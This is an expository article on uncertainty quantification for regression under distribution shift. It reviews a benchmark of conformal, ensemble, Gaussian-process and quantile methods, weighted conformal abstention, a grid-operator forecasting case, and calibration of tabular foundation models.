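Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven datasets. For each dataset they chose a variable along which engineers might really leave the training conditions, such as the age of concrete or the speed of a ship, and compared three settings:

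- **No shift:** a random split.
- **Soft shift:** cases with high values of the variable are less likely to enter the training data. The probability is 82% one standard deviation below the mean, 50% at the mean and 18% one standard deviation above it. All other cases form the test set, so the two sets overlap but differ in emphasis.
- **Hard shift:** the test cases come from conditions with little or no representation in training.

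On five datasets, the hard shift requires extrapolation. The models had to predict the strength of concrete older than 28 days, the heating load of buildings with 40% glazing after training on at most 25%, the output of a power plant in its hottest hours, and the behaviour of a yacht hull and a ship's turbine at higher speeds than in training. On the other two, the test inputs overlap with the training inputs, but their relation to the outcome changes. One covers aircraft engines with a new kind of fault, and the other covers readings from a cheap air-quality sensor in its first winter. The engines have no single shift variable, so their soft shift adds a random fifth of the engines from the new-fault set to the training data.

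Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on training data only and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals over the seven datasets. It reports interval width as a share of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
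| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
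| Conformalised quantiles | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformalised quantiles | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88%* | 0.36* |

*Only for the cases it answers, on the four datasets where it answers any.

Without shift, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under soft shift, average coverage fell modestly, but most methods covered 5 to 10 percentage points less in their worst subgroup than on average. For the concrete, yacht and ship data, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, so the worst subgroup is often the furthest from the training data.

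Part of this gap is chance, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. In the yacht data, with roughly 50 test cases per subgroup, even perfect intervals would cover about 3 points less than average in the worst of three subgroups. With 400 cases in each of five subgroups, the shortfall would be about 1 point. Chance can explain much of the 4-point gap for the last two methods in the table, but not the 10-point gap for the deep ensemble.

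Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval averaged between 40% and 75%. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. These methods averaged 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two.

Much of the loss comes from larger prediction errors. If Gaussian errors grow and the interval width stays the same, 95% coverage falls to 84% when the errors grow by a factor of 1.4, the median increase on the power-plant data, and to 11% when they grow by a factor of 14, the median on the ship data. On the yacht data the factor was 70. Across methods and datasets, the growth in error and the loss of coverage had a rank correlation of 0.74. Even the methods with the smallest errors under hard shift (split conformal, NGBoost and the quantile forest) covered only 40–55%, because their intervals didn't widen enough.

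### No detectable winner

Lawal and colleagues ranked the 11 methods on each dataset by interval score and used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than expected by chance. They found no significant difference without shift ($p=0.23$), under soft shift ($p=0.24$) or under hard shift ($p=0.63$).

Seven datasets are too few to conclude that the methods are equally good. If the methods were equally good, the best and worst average ranks would typically differ by about 4 by chance. Under hard shift they differed by 3.5, from 4.4 for the quantile forest to 7.9 for NGBoost. The usual follow-up test counts two methods as different only if their average ranks are at least 5.7 apart, and the largest possible gap is 10. To reach 5.7, one method would have to beat the other on nearly every dataset, with many other methods ranked between them.

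### Why trees, ensembles and Gaussian processes fail

A tree's outermost leaf contains every input beyond the last cut. If the training buildings have at most 25% glazing, a building with 40% glazing falls in the same leaf of every tree as an otherwise identical one with 25%. A quantile forest therefore uses the same weights for both buildings and gives them the same predictive distribution. Intervals from out-of-bag (OOB) errors are also the same for both, whether or not the errors are weighted.

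In the glazing example, the quantile forest predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the value it had learned at 25% glazing, while the actual average was 25.4. Its intervals were so narrow that this error left nearly every outcome outside them. Coverage was 2% for the quantile forest, NGBoost and boosted quantiles, 3% for split conformal intervals around boosted trees and 4% for conformalised quantiles. On the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with speed, every tree-based method had 0% coverage. Calibration doesn't help, because the amount of widening is based on cases where the predictions were close to the outcomes.

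The networks in a deep ensemble can continue a trend, and they predicted 24.5 for the same buildings. Their predictions also differ more from one another where their errors are larger. Under hard shift, the rank correlation between interval width and absolute error had a median of 0.65 across datasets, compared with about 0.22 for the tree-based quantile methods and about zero for constant-width intervals. But the ensemble's intervals covered only 60% of outcomes. If the errors were Gaussian, the intervals would need to be 2.3 times as wide. Rescaling the spread with past residuals could correct this if the residuals came from the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether residuals from the old conditions would also work.

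The predictions of a Gaussian process with a standard kernel become less certain and return to a fixed average as inputs move away from the training data. The kernel, which determines how fast similarity between cases fades with distance, controls how much the intervals widen. On the ship data, one smooth kernel gave 100% coverage, but its intervals were uninformative because they were twice as wide as the range of outcomes. Tuning replaced it with a rougher kernel, and coverage fell to 80%. On the glazing data, the same kind of replacement raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

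Validation on the training conditions doesn't show which kernel will extrapolate better. Settings that improved the interval score on validation data also tended to improve it on test data without shift (rank correlation 0.33) and under soft shift (0.40), but under hard shift the correlation was only 0.04. More tuning can't help with this, but a few measurements under the new conditions can, as can knowledge from outside the data, such as a physical law that resistance rises with speed.

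### Weighted conformal prediction and abstention

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, is for covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome at each input stays the same. It gives each calibration case the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{density of } x \text{ among new cases}}{\text{density of } x \text{ among training cases}}.$$

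If villas are three times as common among new cases as in the training data, each calibration villa has weight 3. The new case also has a weight, $w(x)$, but its score is unknown, so the method treats the score as infinite. It then sorts the calibration scores and widens the interval by the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 95% of the total weight, which includes $w(x)$.

No finite score is large enough if the new case carries more than 5% of the total weight, which happens when

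$$w(x)>\frac1{19}\sum_i w(X_i).$$

The interval is then infinite, so in effect the method makes no prediction. With equal weights, this happens when there are fewer than 19 calibration cases, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. With unequal weights, the average weight of a new case is about $\sum w^2/\sum w$, which is large enough to make the interval infinite when the effective number of calibration cases, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is below 19.

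Lawal and colleagues combined these weights with conformalised quantiles. They estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from new ones, which requires a batch of new inputs but not their outcomes.

| Data | Effective cases, soft shift | Abstains, soft shift | Coverage of the rest | Abstains, hard shift | Coverage of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 100% | – |
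| Heating load | 12 | 54% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Air sensor | 125 | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |
| Ship turbine | 130 | 0% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Aircraft engines | 203 | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |

Under soft shift, the method abstained often only where the effective number of cases was small. On the six datasets where the true weights were known, replacing the estimated weights with the true ones raised abstention slightly, from 26% to 28%. Errors in the weights were therefore not the cause of the frequent abstention, but more calibration data would reduce it.

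Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. Abstaining is right there because the calibration data contain no errors from the new conditions. But the answers it does give can still be unreliable. On the concrete data, it answered about eight cases per run and covered only 67% of them. In the engine and air-sensor data, the relation between inputs and outcome had changed, which weights based on inputs alone cannot correct. Coverage was good on the cases it answered there, but was not guaranteed.

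A user also needs a plan for abstentions, such as a cautious default, expert review or a new measurement. Without one, 95% coverage on a small share of cases is of little use.

### Calibration data with several rows per machine

The engine data have one row per flight cycle for each engine, and the model predicts how many cycles remain before failure. Lawal and colleagues compared two ways of choosing calibration cases, holding out whole engines or holding out random rows. With random rows, the same engine could supply both training and calibration data. All test rows came from other engines, with no shift in conditions.

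| Method | Coverage, whole engines | Coverage, random rows | Worst subgroup, whole engines | Worst subgroup, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Conformalised quantiles | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% |
| Weighted conformalised quantiles | 95% | 94% | 86% | 81% |

A model predicts a row more easily if it has trained on other rows from the same engine. When rows are split at random, the calibration errors are smaller than the errors on a new engine, so the intervals are too narrow. They are 10–30% narrower, which makes them look better. The subgroups are bands of remaining life, so the worst figures can fall in the band where a maintenance decision is due.

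Out-of-bag residuals have the same weakness. An ordinary forest bootstraps individual rows, so most of the trees that omit one row of an engine have trained on other rows from the same engine. Sampling whole engines would avoid this and better reflect the amount of evidence, because 600 calibration rows from 14 engines contain far less information about new engines than 600 rows from 600 engines.

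### Forecasts over time

Random splits are least suitable for time series, where conditions drift and successive errors tend to be similar. Besher and colleagues found that no method performed best overall in their experiments on single series, groups of series, and data that vary over space and time. Generative models and pretrained forecasting models, which can forecast a series without training on it, offered markedly different trade-offs between accuracy and computing time.

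The Norwegian grid operator Statnett provides a more detailed example of what a wrapper can miss. In March 2026, its data scientists described forecasts of the flow of reserve power through the cables between Norway and Denmark. Reserve power keeps supply and demand in balance, and Statnett needs a range of likely flows to prevent overloads. The point forecasts come from LightGBM, which fits boosted trees. The table gives results for 80% intervals on about 5,600 unseen quarter-hours, with widths in megawatts. Lower interval scores are better.

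| Method | Width | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training residuals | 146 | 74% | 307 |
| Held-out residuals | 175 | 80% | 301 |
| Residuals from similar predictions | 153 | 78% | 301 |
| Residuals from the last 20 quarter-hours | 148 | 56% | 413 |
| Split conformal | 175 | 80% | 300 |
| Conformal, scaled by a second model | 155 | 78% | 269 |
| Boosted quantiles | 151 | 80% | 218 |
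| Conformalised boosted quantiles | 155 | 81% | 218 |
| Bayesian network, Gaussian | 220 | 80% | 318 |
| Bayesian network, asymmetric Laplace | 180 | 76% | 308 |

The flow cannot exceed the cable's available capacity, which is known in advance for each direction and is sometimes zero. Using these limits as the interval, without any model, gives a width of 304 and 100% coverage, so the score is also 304. Split conformal intervals scored only 4 points better. They had exactly the intended coverage, but because their width was constant, they included impossible flows when capacity was small and left out likely ones when it was large.

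Scaling the residuals with a second model closed just over a third of the gap between split conformal intervals and boosted quantiles, but the scaled intervals are still symmetric. When the forecast flow is at the capacity limit, all the uncertainty lies on one side, and boosted quantiles can reflect this. However, they require training new models with a different loss, so they are not a wrapper. A second model that predicts quantiles of the signed residuals would also allow asymmetry while keeping the original forecaster, but Statnett doesn't report trying one.

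Clipping the best intervals to the capacity limits improved their score from 218 to 214. Clipping can never worsen the score, because no outcome lies outside those limits. Statnett clipped only the best intervals, although the constant-width intervals included more impossible values, so the gap between them in the table is probably larger than it would be if both were clipped. The Bayesian networks were also at a disadvantage because they made their own point forecasts, with an average error of about 66 megawatts, compared with 49 for LightGBM.

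### Models that output distributions directly

Tabular foundation models might make wrappers unnecessary. These neural networks learn to predict from a huge number of datasets, many or all of them synthetic. Given the user's training cases and a new input, they return a prediction without further fitting. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) note in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* that two leading examples produce full distributions by design, although benchmarks mostly score their point predictions. TabPFN gives probabilities for 5,000 ranges of the outcome, and TabICL gives 999 quantiles.

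TabPFN's pretraining minimises the log score on outcomes withheld from the network. A perfectly trained network would return the Bayesian predictive distribution, with the collection of pretraining datasets as the prior. This distribution includes noise and uncertainty about the true relationship. It is calibrated on average over datasets like those in pretraining, but a real dataset may be unlike them.

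The largest test for regression is *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), which used 81 datasets, each with at most 5,000 training cases and five random splits. Seven of the foundation models produced distributions. The table gives medians over the datasets for three of these models and three conventional methods. The CRPS is in units of the outcome's standard deviation. The coverage error is the deviation from 90% coverage over all cases plus the deviation in a poorly covered region of the inputs.

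| Model | $R^2$ | CRPS | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.134 | 5.6 points |
| Causilo | 0.89 | 0.143 | 5.0 points |
| TabICL 2 | 0.87 | 0.145 | 5.4 points |
| Bayesian additive regression trees | 0.85 | 0.195 | 9.8 points |
| RealMLP, a tuned neural network | 0.85 | 0.168 | 11.3 points |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.74 | 0.244 | 23.7 points |

Conformalising the foundation models' quantiles changed their marginal coverage little, because it was already close to 90%. For every model, coverage in the poorly covered region was lower than marginal coverage. Zhao and colleagues tried nine conformal methods, several of which adapt the correction to the input, and none reliably closed this gap. For ordinary tables with random splits, a wrapper therefore adds little to a good foundation model except a guarantee of marginal coverage.

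The comparison with older methods is less conclusive. XGBoost usually predicts tabular data well, so an $R^2$ far below that of the other tree-based method suggests it was poorly set up for quantiles. The benchmark also omitted random forests with OOB errors and boosted trees with a conformal wrapper. It used only random splits, so it didn't test how foundation models behave under distribution shift.

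In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026) report that TabPFN had the best CRPS and log score on most datasets. It was especially well calibrated in small samples, but networks trained for the task were sometimes better calibrated in larger ones. They suggest combining foundation models with recalibration.

*Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (Park, Park and Chang, 2026) compares two ways of using 1,536 labelled cases with TabPFN and TabICL. Each model received either all the cases or only 512, with the other 1,024 kept for conformal calibration. On average over nine simulated problems, calibration brought both models' marginal coverage closer to the 95% target and reduced errors in coverage at individual inputs. However, point predictions were less accurate because the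 models had fewer cases to learn from.

These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues. Park and colleagues chose simulated problems with rapid oscillations, skewed noise or outcomes in two separate clusters, which probably differ more from the pretraining data than most of the 81 public datasets do. They also used prediction sets made up of the most probable values, which may form several separate ranges, instead of a single central interval. For outcomes in two clusters, this made the sets 15–56% shorter than conformalised quantile intervals, which have to include the gap between the clusters.

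Some foundation models don't give a distribution, so their users need a wrapper as much as users of a random forest do. LimiX-2 had the best average rank for $R^2$ in the test by Zhao and colleagues, but it returns only point predictions for regression. Mitra has no interface for quantiles, so *FIRE* (2026), a method for combining data of low and high accuracy, adds fixed percentiles of held-out residuals to Mitra's predictions.

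A predictive distribution also doesn't show how accurately the model estimates the true mean. A chemist who asks whether the average yield of a reaction exceeds a threshold needs a confidence interval for that average. Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, found that refitting on ordinary bootstrap samples can greatly overstate how much a foundation model's predictions vary between training sets. Adding this bootstrap variance to residual noise would then make intervals too wide. Perturbing the outcomes with a wild bootstrap estimated the variation better but didn't account for bias. On seven real tasks with small training sets, confidence intervals covered a reference value on average 61–84% of the time without an allowance for bias and 97–100% of the time with one.

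Evidence from classification shouldn't count against these models in regression, which is a different problem. In *High Performance, Low Reliability*, De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) tested conformal sets of class labels on 112 datasets. They grouped cases by the number of labels in the set and recorded the lowest coverage of any group. Foundation models separated the classes better than boosted trees but scored lower on this measure, at 0.49–0.52 against 0.53–0.54. A model that rarely produces large sets has few cases in those groups, which makes a low minimum more likely by chance. Zhao and colleagues compared predicted class probabilities with observed frequencies on 160 datasets and found nearly all the foundation models better calibrated than boosted trees.
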